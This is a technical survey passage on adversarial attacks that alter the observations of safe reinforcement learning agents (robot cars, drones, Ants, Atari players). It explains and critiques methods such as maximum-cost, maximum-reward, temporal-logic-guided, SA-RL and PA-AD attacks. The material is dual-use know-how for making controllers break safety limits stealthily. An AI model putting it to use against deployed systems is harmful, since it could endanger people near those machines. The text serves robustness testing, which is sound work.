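In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of inputs to alter affects an attack on a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the sensor readings, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the front readings, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. If the budget limits each reading separately,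 a perfect search over all readings would do at least as well as one restricted to the front, because it could leave the other readings unchanged. If the restricted attack does better, the unrestricted search must have missed stronger attacks. If the budget limits the total change, concentrating it on fewer readings can itself make the attack stronger.

The racing tasks that Duan and colleagues used also contain hazards and boundaries that the car is supposed to avoid, but their tables list only reward, so they don't show whether DAPGD made the cars any less safe.

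## Directing the attack at the safety constraint

Most attacks on agents try to change an action or to lower the reward. The claim about Car-Run limits only the safety cost, and an agent can lose most of its reward without adding to that cost. Suppose a car chooses one of three actions at each step:

| Action | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise | 1 | 0 |
| Speed | 1.5 | 1 |

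Without an attack, the agent cruises. An attacker who wants to lower the reward looks for a false observation that makes the car brake, which leaves it stopped and safe. An attacker who wants to raise the safety cost makes the car speed. An attacker who wants to raise the reward does the same, because speeding is the only action that has a higher reward than cruising.

Liu and colleagues tried a reward-lowering attack on agents in four of their simulated tasks, and the mean safety cost did not rise in any of them. On Car-Run, the reward fell from 561 to 497 and the cost from 0.16 to 0. When the attack raised the reward instead, with the same limit on each change, the same agents had a mean cost of 184. Testing them only with the reward-lowering attack would have made them look robustly safe.

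### Tempting policies

The reward-raising attack relies on the idea that breaking a constraint often increases reward. Suppose each episode of the three-action example lasts one step and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. The best policy within the limit speeds in 20% of episodes and cruises in the rest, for an average reward of 1.1. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. Speeding in 30% of episodes and cruising in the rest is tempting because it earns an average of 1.15, but its expected cost of 0.3 exceeds the limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

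Some problems have no tempting policies. If speeding earned a reward of only 0.8, the agent would have no reason to speed, and an attacker who raised the reward would never cause a violation. The same holds if the limit is so loose that the most rewarding policy already meets it. Liu and colleagues set such problems aside because ordinary training for reward would solve them. A tester cannot set them aside so easily, because some violations do not increase reward. Speeding does in Car-Run, but a collision usually does not, so an attack that raises reward may be a poor way to look for collisions.

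Where tempting policies exist, the best constrained policy uses up its whole cost allowance. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the best policy had an expected cost of 0.05 when the limit was 0.2. Before each episode, the agent could toss a weighted coin and follow a tempting policy with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{d - V_c^{\text{best}}}{V_c^{\text{tempting}} - V_c^{\text{best}}},$$

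where $d$ is the limit and $V_c$ is a policy's expected total cost. If the tempting policy always speeds, at a cost of 1, then $\alpha = 0.15/0.95 \approx 0.16$. The mixture has an expected cost of exactly 0.2 and earns more than the supposed best policy, which therefore was not the best.

The proof requires an agent that remembers the coin toss throughout the episode, so it doesn't cover policies that act only on the current observation. Liu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because in most environments the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set. Connectedness guarantees that some policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit, but that policy might earn less reward than one whose cost is below the limit.

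Any attack that adds cost pushes an agent already at its limit over it. Trained agents are only roughly optimal, however. Liu and colleagues trained agents with a cost limit of 5, and in four of their six tasks the undefended agents had a mean cost of 1.3 or less without an attack. These agents had some margin, so the theorem alone does not explain why they were so fragile.

### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers

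Let $\nu$ be the attacker's rule for replacing each true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, within the budget. The agent then acts on $\nu(s)$, and $\pi\circ\nu$ denotes the resulting behaviour. Liu and colleagues define a maximum-cost (MC) and a maximum-reward (MR) attacker:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}} = \arg\max_{\nu} V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}, \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}} = \arg\max_{\nu} V_r^{\pi\circ\nu},$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total reward. They also prove that neither attacker gains anything by randomising, so one fixed false observation for each state is enough.

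Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the expected cost at all, and stealthy if it does not lower the expected reward. An attack that raises the cost from 0 to 3 is therefore effective, even though it doesn't refute a claim that the cost stays within a limit of 5. An attack that makes a car arrive suspiciously early still counts as stealthy. They defend this one-sided definition of stealth by arguing that operators usually set alarms for poor performance and rarely for performance that is too good.

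The MR attacker is guaranteed to be effective and stealthy if the agent under attack is the best policy within the cost limit and the budget is large enough for the attack to raise the agent's reward above its undisturbed level. This follows because an attacked agent still chooses an action in each true state, so it counts as a policy. If that policy earns more than the best policy within the limit, it is tempting, and every tempting policy breaks the limit.

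The first condition matters because an attack can also raise the reward of a mediocre agent by correcting its mistakes. If the car in the example needlessly brakes half the time, a false observation that makes it cruise raises its reward from 0.5 to 1 without adding any safety cost. Testers usually can't show that a trained network is optimal, so the guarantee is a reason to try the attack, but they still have to measure the safety cost.

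Finding the true maximum requires planning over the whole episode. Liu and colleagues use a cheaper version that consults the agent's critics at each step:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})}\big[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

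These attacks use a critic, like those already described, but have a different aim. Each search takes up to 200 gradient steps. The printed update rule is probably a misprint, because it subtracts the gradient, which would minimise the critic's estimate. A tester who copied it for the MR attack would build the harmless reward-lowering attack instead.

The version that needs less compute can miss the combined effect of repeated attacks, because $Q_c^{\pi}$ estimates future cost on the assumption that the agent sees the true state from the next step onwards. If a competent car is in the middle of the corridor, it can correct any single bad turn. The estimated cost is therefore close to zero for every action, and the MC attacker has almost no gradient to follow, even though a series of bad turns could take the car out of the corridor. The MR attacker is less affected because reward differs between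 actions at almost every step. Fan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a physical robot's safety critic to attack it. The critic's estimates were nearly flat within the attack budget, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also adapted MAD, the attack that changes the agent's action distribution as much as possible. Their adaptive version, AMAD, attacks only where the agent's expected future cost is high:

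$$\nu_{\text{AMAD}}(s) = \begin{cases}\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) & \text{if } V_c^{\pi}(s)\ge\xi,\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\xi$ is set so that AMAD acts in the riskiest tenth of states. A large change of action is more likely to cause a violation near the boundary than far from it. But like MAD, AMAD does not push the action in any particular direction.

### How much cost one false observation can add

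Liu and colleagues bound the expected cost that an attacker can add by falsifying a single observation. Three quantities describe the agent and its situation. The smoothness constant $L$ limits how sharply the policy reacts: if the observation moves by a distance $x$, the total variation distance between the old and new action distributions is at most $Lx$. The highest cost for one step is $C_m$. The highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step is $p_s$. Then

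$$\text{added cost} \le 2L\epsilon\Big(p_s\,C_m + \frac{\gamma\,C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is $0.1\,(p_s + 99)$. It rises from 9.9 when no action can lead directly to an unsafe state to 10.0 when some action is certain to, an increase of about 1%. The bound therefore barely supports Liu and colleagues' reading of the $p_s$ term as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, though the advice is sensible.

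The 99 comes from the very pessimistic assumption that after one wrong action the agent may violate the constraint at every later step. A competent agent will usually recover once its observations are accurate again. The same proof works with a lower ceiling on future cost. If the agent's expected future cost is at most 2 from any state it could reach next, the second term becomes $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. The bound then ranges from 0.198 to 0.298, and immediate danger accounts for a third of the larger figure. A tester can estimate such a ceiling from undisturbed runs that start in many different states, but an estimate does not prove the bound.

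For an attack on every observation, the corresponding bound is

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le d + 2L\epsilon\,C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With the same numbers, the bound allows an added cost of more than 20,000. But a discounted cost of at most 1 per step can never exceed 100 in total, so the bound rules nothing out. With a limit of 5, the bound excludes some outcomes only when $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.0024, a twentieth of the value in the example. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the added cost falls to zero as the budget or the smoothness constant does. The bounds are correct in that case, but they do not help anyone judge an agent at a realistic budget.

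### Results on undefended agents

The experiments used three simulated robots, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", in two tasks each, Run (the corridor task) and Circle. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving round a circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle, so the tempting policies leave the strip. Liu and colleagues trained the agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalizes safety cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. For each task they trained five agents from different random seeds and ran each for 50 episodes under each attack. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode for agents without adversarial training, at budgets of 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

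| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

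On Car-Run, both new attacks raised the mean cost from 0.16 to about 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. If the test episodes had the same 200 steps as the training runs, and the car broke only the speed limit, it was speeding on 92% of steps. The cost hardly varied between episodes, with a standard deviation below 1. On Drone-Run, where training runs had 100 steps, the MC attack gave a cost of 79.0 with no variation. In both tasks, the cost seems to have reached its maximum, with the vehicle gaining speed in its first steps and breaking the limit on all the rest. Neither task can therefore show which attack is stronger.

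Random noise alone raised the mean cost above 5 in four of the six tasks, so a tester could have shown without using a gradient that these cars and drones can exceed an undiscounted limit of 5. Under AMAD, the Car-Run agents had a mean cost of 3.7, which counts as "effective" by Liu and colleagues' definition but is still within that limit.

The new attacks succeeded except in Drone-Circle. There, MC and MR raised the cost to 24.1 and 20.0, less than AMAD's 29.0 and about half of plain MAD's 42.0. Reward also fell from 707 to 153 under MC and 122 under MR, so MR failed at its own aim of maximising reward. The critics may have been inaccurate, or the step-by-step search may have chosen actions that looked effective but made the drone lose control. Crashes could also have cut the episodes short, limiting their total cost, as Fan and colleagues observed in the same task under their own attack.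 Liu and colleagues report only totals per episode, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The maximum-reward attack was stealthy in four of the six tasks. Besides Car-Run, these were Drone-Run, where it raised the reward from 346 to 359, Ant-Run (703 to 714) and Ant-Circle (187 to 232). On Car-Circle the reward fell from 447 to 296, but the cost rose to 89.2, so the attack can cause many violations even when the second condition of its guarantee fails.

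AMAD raised the cost more than MAD in only three of the six tasks, although Liu and colleagues describe it as more effective. It did, however, alter only about a tenth of the observations. The comparison between older and newer attacks is also uneven, because MAD and AMAD had 60 gradient steps per decision, while MC and MR had 200. The extra steps probably don't explain the difference between costs of 4 and 184 on Car-Run, but they could matter where the costs are closer.

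The results also depend on how the agent learned. Liu and colleagues attacked Car-Run agents trained with three other constrained methods, all with a mean cost below 0.5 when undisturbed. The MC attack raised the cost to 27 for FOCOPS, 23 for CVPO, and between 42 and 168 for SAC-Lagrangian, depending on a training setting that controls how random the actions are. The two groups with the highest undisturbed reward, which roughly means the fastest cars, also had the highest costs under attack. This fits the idea that agents close to a limit are easy to push over it, though seven groups are too few to establish a trend.

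The MC attack did more damage than MR on all of these additional Car-Run agents, so MR's advantage in some of the main tasks does not hold generally. Liu and colleagues also tried weighted mixtures of the two objectives and found no weighting that was consistently best. They suspect that the outcome depends on which critic is more accurate. On Car-Circle, three mixtures gave costs between 75 and 85, compared with 38.6 for MC alone and 89.2 for MR alone. A mixture is therefore a reasonable addition when a tester does not know which critic is more accurate, but on Drone-Circle running MAD too would have been wise.

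### Attacks on rules about the order of events

A safety critic can direct an attack only at violations that the cost signal counts, and rules about order or timing may have no such signal. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) attack such rules directly in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*. They write each rule in probabilistic computation tree logic, which assigns probabilities to statements built from the linear temporal logic operators $F$ (eventually), $G$ (always) and $U$ (until). A program called a model checker then computes these probabilities from a complete model of the system to measure how much an attack changes them.

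One of their agents drives a taxi on a grid, carries two passengers in turn and has to refuel on the way. The failure they call "deadlock1" has the probability

$$P\big(\textit{fuel}\ge 4\;\;U\;\;G(\textit{jobs}=1 \,\wedge\, \neg\textit{empty} \,\wedge\, \textit{pass})\big).$$

In words, the taxi keeps at least 4 units of fuel until a point after which, for ever, it has finished one job, has fuel in the tank and has a passenger on board. The second passenger never gets out. Gross and colleagues test for this failure as follows:

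1. Starting from the first state, the program asks the policy for its action, lists the possible next states with their probabilities, and repeats this for every new state. The result is a Markov chain, a map of everything the taxi can do under this policy. The model checker finds that the probability of the failure is 0.
2. The program builds the map again, but passes each state through an attack before the policy receives it. The attack applies FGSM to a single feature of the state. When it changes the feature named "done" by 1, the probability rises to 0.19.
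3. The difference between the two probabilities is the property impact of that feature. The attacker calculates it for every feature and attacks the one with the largest impact.

The impact is an absolute difference, so an attack that made a failure less likely would also score well. A tester therefore has to check the direction of the change. When the probability of failure without the attack is 0, as it is here, the attack can only raise it.

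Gross and colleagues can also find the worst attack on a feature exactly. For each reachable state, they collect every action that some permitted false value of the feature would trigger, and let the attacker choose among these actions. The model checker then calculates which choices make the failure most likely. For "deadlock1" the maximum probability is 0.44, and the FGSM-based attack had reached less than half of that. The shortfall was larger for another failure, in which the taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board. Changing the fuel reading by up to 2 could make this failure certain, but the FGSM-based attack reached a probability of only 0.25. Testers of larger agents rarely have an exact worst case to compare their results against.

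Applying FGSM to the whole observation at once left both probabilities at 0. Gross and colleagues explain that some failures require the agent to make correct decisions. To reach "deadlock1", the taxi has to complete one job, pick up the next passenger and then keep refuelling, which it will not do if the attack disrupts too many of its decisions. A collision does not require such a sequence. In a task with moving obstacles, FGSM on the whole observation raised the probability of a collision within 100 steps by 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the single-feature attack.

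The exact method needs the environment's transition probabilities and a model small enough to fit in memory. The states in these experiments are short lists of whole numbers, and Gross and colleagues used a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway with fewer pixels. The exact maximum also covers only changes to one feature at a time. In the collision task, it was an increase of 0.86, slightly less than FGSM achieved when it could change every feature.

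### Attacks guided by signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) suits robots better because it expresses rules about real-valued signals, such as position and speed, over stated periods of time. STL assigns each run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the number is the margin by which the run satisfies or breaks the rule. *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses this number as the objective in a contest between a controller and a hostile environment.

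An invented rule for the Car-Run car shows how an attacker can use the margin. Whenever the car is more than 1.8 from the centre line, it must be back within 1.5 at most three steps later. If $y_t$ is the car's lateral position at step $t$, the rule for steps 0 to 4 and its margin are

$$G_{[0,4]}\big(|y|>1.8 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,3]}\,|y|\le 1.5\big),$$

$$\rho = \min_{0\le t\le 4}\;\max\Big(1.8-|y_t|,\;\max_{0\le k\le 3}\big(1.5-|y_{t+k}|\big)\Big).$$

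The first term inside the outer maximum is positive if the car has not gone beyond 1.8, so that the rule requires nothing at that step. The second is positive if the car gets back in time. The outer minimum selects the worst step. Two possible runs look like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre, no attack | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
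| Distance from centre, under attack | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In both runs the car goes beyond 1.8 at step 2. Without the attack it is back at 1.4 two steps later, and the margin for the whole run is 0.2, set at step 1. Under attack, it gets no closer to the centre than 1.7 by step 5. The first term at step 2 is $-0.1$ and the second is $-0.2$, so the margin at that step and for the whole run is $-0.1$. The attack has broken the rule without taking the car past the corridor's boundary at 2. The position part of the Car-Run cost is zero in both runs, so an accurate safety critic would have no basis for favouring the attacked run.

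A margin also helps guide the search before any violation occurs. The violation count is zero for every safe run, but an attacker can see progress when the margin falls from 0.2 to 0.05. But the minimum and maximum in the margin normally pass the gradient to a single step, so attackers may replace them with smooth approximations that involve more of the run. If a rule covers both position and speed, the attacker also has to scale these quantities because they have different units, and the search may otherwise concentrate on the wrong part of the rule.

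*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) develops safety-violation attacks of this kind for robots and other software-controlled machines. The 2026 journal version, by Jiang and colleagues, defines the safe reinforcement learning problem in signal temporal logic (STL) and shows that even optimal policies are susceptible to altered observations. According to Fan and colleagues, the attack needs the target's gradients and a written safety specification but no critics. It therefore suits a tester who has the finished policy and its requirements but not the critic networks from training.

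A written specification is not always available either. *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses STL mining, which infers rules from data, and then searches for perturbations that break the rules. It also identifies the critical periods in which to apply them. A mined rule describes how a system has behaved, so it may be stricter than what the designers claimed. If a car has always stayed within 1.2 of the centre line, a mined rule might set the limit there, and an attack that moved the car to 1.4 would break that rule but stay within the designers' limit of 2.

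## Attacks planned over a whole episode

Suppose an attacker can push an agent in state A into either of two actions. The first has a cost of 0.2 and ends the episode safely. The second has no immediate cost but leads to state B, where every action has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. An attacker who compares only immediate costs chooses the first action, while one who plans ahead chooses the second and raises the total cost from 0.2 to 1, or to 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

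An attacker with an accurate safety critic would avoid this mistake, because the critic's estimate for the second action includes the cost in B. But the critic fails if B also has a free and safe exit, which the agent always takes unless a false observation makes it take the action that costs 1. The critic's estimates are for an agent that observes the true state from the next step onwards, so its estimate for the move to B is 0, and an attacker who relies on it still causes a cost of only 0.2. An attacker who plans for a second attack in B still causes 0.99. This attacker may not have to do anything in A, because a well-trained agent will go to B by itself to avoid the cost of 0.2.

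*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small decision problems of this sort to show that four common step-by-step attacks can miss the strongest attack. These four attacks make the agent's best action less likely, make its worst action more likely, minimise the critic's estimate, or, like MAD, change the action distribution as much as possible. Each can work well in practice, but none accounts for what a later attack could add.

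### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who wants to escape notice has a reason to act rarely. In an episode of 300 steps there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ ways to choose which observations to alter, so Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the search with a simple rule. Their strategically timed attack measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

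$$g(s) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s),$$

and alters the observation only when $g(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. In Pong, the agent hardly cares which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. When the ball is about to arrive, the gap is large and one wrong move loses the point.

Once the rule selects a step, the attacker looks for a small change that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. To find this change, Lin and colleagues used a slower optimisation method than FGSM and stopped once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007. They attacked DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

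For DQN, the attacker has to turn Q-values into probabilities with a softmax before measuring the gap, so the gap depends on the scale of the rewards. If an agent values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, the gap is 0.05. If its designers had multiplied every reward by 100, the values would be 100 and 90 and the gap would be 0.9999, though the agent could behave the same. The same threshold $\beta$ can therefore select very different numbers of steps on two agents. The share of steps attacked, which Lin and colleagues plot, is easier to compare across agents.

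The rule also relies on the agent's preferences, which may have little to do with safety. An agent can strongly prefer one of two safe actions because it earns more reward. A tester with a safety critic could instead use the difference between the highest and lowest estimated safety cost over the available actions. This would still miss state A in the second version of the example if the attack in A depended on another in B.

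If the attacker may act before every decision, as in the Car-Run claim, choosing when to attack adds no power in principle. An ideal planner can leave any observation unchanged, so it does at least as well as an attacker restricted to a quarter of the steps. Timing matters when the claim limits how many observations the attacker may alter, or when an attacker with a weaker search wastes effort or spoils a later opportunity by attacking too early.

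### The attacker's own decision process

An ideal planner is easier to define than to build. When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent and its environment as one larger environment. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the strongest observation attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this into a practical attack. The attacker's Markov decision process has these parts:

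- Its states are the true states $s$ of the original environment.
- Its actions are the false observations $\tilde{s}$ that the budget permits in $s$, a set written $B(s)$.
- Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so the attacker receives $-r_t$ when the agent receives $r_t$.
- Its next state depends on the true state and on whatever action the agent takes after receiving $\tilde{s}$:

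$$\hat{P}(s'\mid s,\tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

To attack a safety constraint, the tester replaces $-r_t$ with the safety cost $c_t$. The highest discounted cost $W(s)$ that any attacker can cause from state $s$ then satisfies

$$W(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,W(s')\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding equation for reward in 2020, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Their proof also works for cost because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The solution to the cost equation is the true maximum-cost attacker, which Liu and colleagues approximated one step at a time with the agent's critic.

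For a small problem, a program can solve the equation by starting with $W = 0$ in every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In the second version of the example, the first pass gives $W(B) = 1$ and $W(A) = 0.2$, the same answer in A as the step-by-step attack gives. The second pass raises $W(A)$ to 0.99, and further passes change nothing. In general, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

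The attacker's reward has to match the claim under test. The Car-Run claim is about undiscounted cost, so an attacker trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ might neglect violations late in the episode. Without discounting, the best attack can depend on how much time remains, so the attacker's state has to include the step number. If the steps missing after a crash count as violations in the claim, they must also count in the attacker's reward. Otherwise the attacker may learn to keep the vehicle from crashing so that it can accumulate more cost.

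If a claim limits the probability of any violation during an episode, the attacker can receive a reward of 1 at the first violation and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, $W$ is then the highest probability of a violation that the attacker can cause. If the claim allows only 20 altered observations per episode, the attacker's state must also include how many are left. If the agent has memory, the state must include its contents too, because they affect how the agent responds to a false observation.

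The word "constraint" can be misleading in this literature. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) treats robustness during training as a constraint that sets a minimum on the agent's return under attack. An agent can meet this constraint and still exceed a limit on safety cost.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attacker's process with an agent that moves through a grid towards a target while avoiding traps. The agent stores its policy in a table, not a neural network. Without an attack, it reaches the target. The attacker can replace the agent's observed position with that of an adjacent cell, and the best attack makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly without ever finishing. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With their discount factor of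 0.9 and a penalty of 1 each time the agent hits a trap, the discounted loss cannot exceed 10.

The table has no steep gradients or other network quirks for the attacker to exploit. The policy fails because it treats the observed position as exact, when it may be off by one cell. So making a network's output smoother may still leave the agent with a policy that is unsafe when its observations are slightly wrong.

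### Three ways to learn an attack

Most agents have far too many states for a program to update them all, so an attacker has to learn from sampled episodes. Robust Sarsa learns only a critic. The name Sarsa comes from the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that the method uses for each update. The attacker runs the finished agent, records these sequences and trains a network so that

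$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

The penalty on sharp changes in value, which makes this version "robust", gives the later search a more reliable gradient. The attacker then searches for an observation that leads to an action with a low Q-value. For a safety test, the tester records $c_t$ instead of $r_t$ and looks for a high Q-value. The tester can therefore build a safety critic even if the developers haven't released one.

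Robust Sarsa is still a step-by-step attack. It learns from undisturbed runs, so in the second version of the example it too would choose the cost of 0.2.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed an attack, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, that trains a policy for the attacker's decision process. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change for every coordinate of the observation. The attack reduces any change that exceeds the budget, and the agent acts on the altered observation. The attacker then receives the negative of the agent's reward, or the safety cost, and a standard method such as PPO updates its network. Over many episodes, the attacker can learn harmless-looking changes that make damaging ones possible later.

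SA-RL doesn't need the agent's gradients, because it uses only the outcome of each change. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, Robust Sarsa cut the agents' reward to less than a tenth of normal, mostly by making them stop. SA-RL made them move backwards, so their reward became negative.

Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director, divides the work between a trained network, the director, and a gradient search, the actor. Against an agent with a deterministic policy, each step runs as follows:

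1. The director receives the true state and outputs a target action $\hat{a}$, the one that it expects to do the most damage in the long run.
2. The actor searches within the budget for an observation that brings the agent's action as close as possible to the target. For motor commands, it minimises $\lVert \mu(\tilde{s}) - \hat{a} \rVert$. For a list of actions, it raises the target's probability above that of every other action.
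3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward, or the safety cost, and updates its policy.

If the agent samples its actions from probabilities, the director outputs a direction in which to shift those probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack has this form. They reason that if the probabilities in a single state move along a straight line, the agent's expected return rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same, so it is lowest at one end of the line.

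That argument applies to probabilities, not to the size of a motor command. A moderate turn may steer a car into a post that a sharp turn would avoid. The exact search in step 2 could still produce the moderate turn, but Sun and colleagues usually replaced that search with one FGSM step, which may not produce it.

The two-input policy from earlier outputs a steering command of 0.05 for the true state, and changes of up to 0.02 per input can move the command anywhere between $-0.05$ and 0.15. If the director's target is 0, an FGSM step uses the whole budget and overshoots to $-0.05$, which is no closer to the target than before. PGD with smaller steps can stop at 0. PGD is therefore the better choice for the actor when the safe region has narrow obstacles, although it makes each training step slower.

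### Search size, cost and access

The Ant robot's observation has 111 coordinates, but its policy controls only eight motors. This makes the learning problem much smaller for PA-AD than for SA-RL:

| | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker trains | A critic | A policy that outputs a false observation | A policy that outputs a target action |
| Search at each step on Ant | 111 values, by gradient | 111 values, learned by trial and error | 8 values, learned by trial and error, then 111 by gradient |
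| Access to the agent's weights | Needed for the gradient search | Not needed | Needed for the gradient search |
| Practice in the environment | Undisturbed runs | Attacked runs | Attacked runs |
| Takes later attacks into account | No | Yes | Yes |

All three attacks also need the reward or safety cost during training, and must be able to read and replace the true observation during the attack. SA-RL is the obvious choice for a tester who can run the agent but not inspect it. PA-AD needs the agent's weights, so it suits developers, who already have them. It loses its advantage when an agent has more action values than observation values, because its director then has a larger problem to solve than SA-RL does.

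Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time to train than SA-RL on the three robots with timings for both. For Ant, training one attacker over 5 million steps took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 with SA-RL. But a single attacker is rarely enough. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. At 3.76 hours each, training 50 attackers for Ant would take about 190 hours. For Robust Sarsa, there were 30 trained critics to choose from. Andam and colleagues found in their work on importance sampling that the best settings for one agent often fail on another, so a tester may have to repeat the search for every agent.

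The difference in search size is greatest for images. SA-RL has to choose all 28,224 values in four stacked Atari frames, while PA-AD's director chooses among at most 18 actions. At the start of training, SA-RL's output is little better than random noise, which has far less effect than a gradient step on inputs of this size. The agent therefore chooses almost the same actions as it would without the attack, and the attacker gets almost no feedback about which changes help. PA-AD uses gradients to compute the pixel changes, so even the director's first random choices can change what the agent does.

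The Atari results fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of training steps and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 episodes. A DQN agent playing Pong scored 21 without an attack, 20 under SA-RL and $-21$, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD. In Freeway, SA-RL left the score at 34 and PA-AD reduced it to 9. The Pong attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0002, so the attacker needs access to the policy's input after the conversion to 8 bits, as in the first Atari attacks.

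SA-RL was much more competitive on simulated robots with low-dimensional observations. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for PPO agents without adversarial training.

| Robot | Coordinates | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
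| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both planned attacks did more damage than both step-by-step attacks on every robot. PA-AD's lead over SA-RL was largest on Ant, which has the longest observation, but SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah. Attacks are safer to compare within one table than across papers. MAD left Walker2d with a reward of 4,469 in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results but 2,869 in these, even though Sun and colleagues used agents that Zhang and colleagues had released.

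All these attackers learned to lower reward, and the results do not include a safety cost. A robot that runs backwards has failed at its task but may not have broken any safety limit. Planning further ahead does not correct the wrong objective, so a tester has to train the attacker on safety cost from the start.

### What "optimal" means for an attacker

Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every exact solution to its search problem is a strongest attacker within the budget. SA-RL meets this definition, and so does PA-AD with an exact actor. The definition applies only to the search problem, and training may end far from an exact solution. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their trained attacker.

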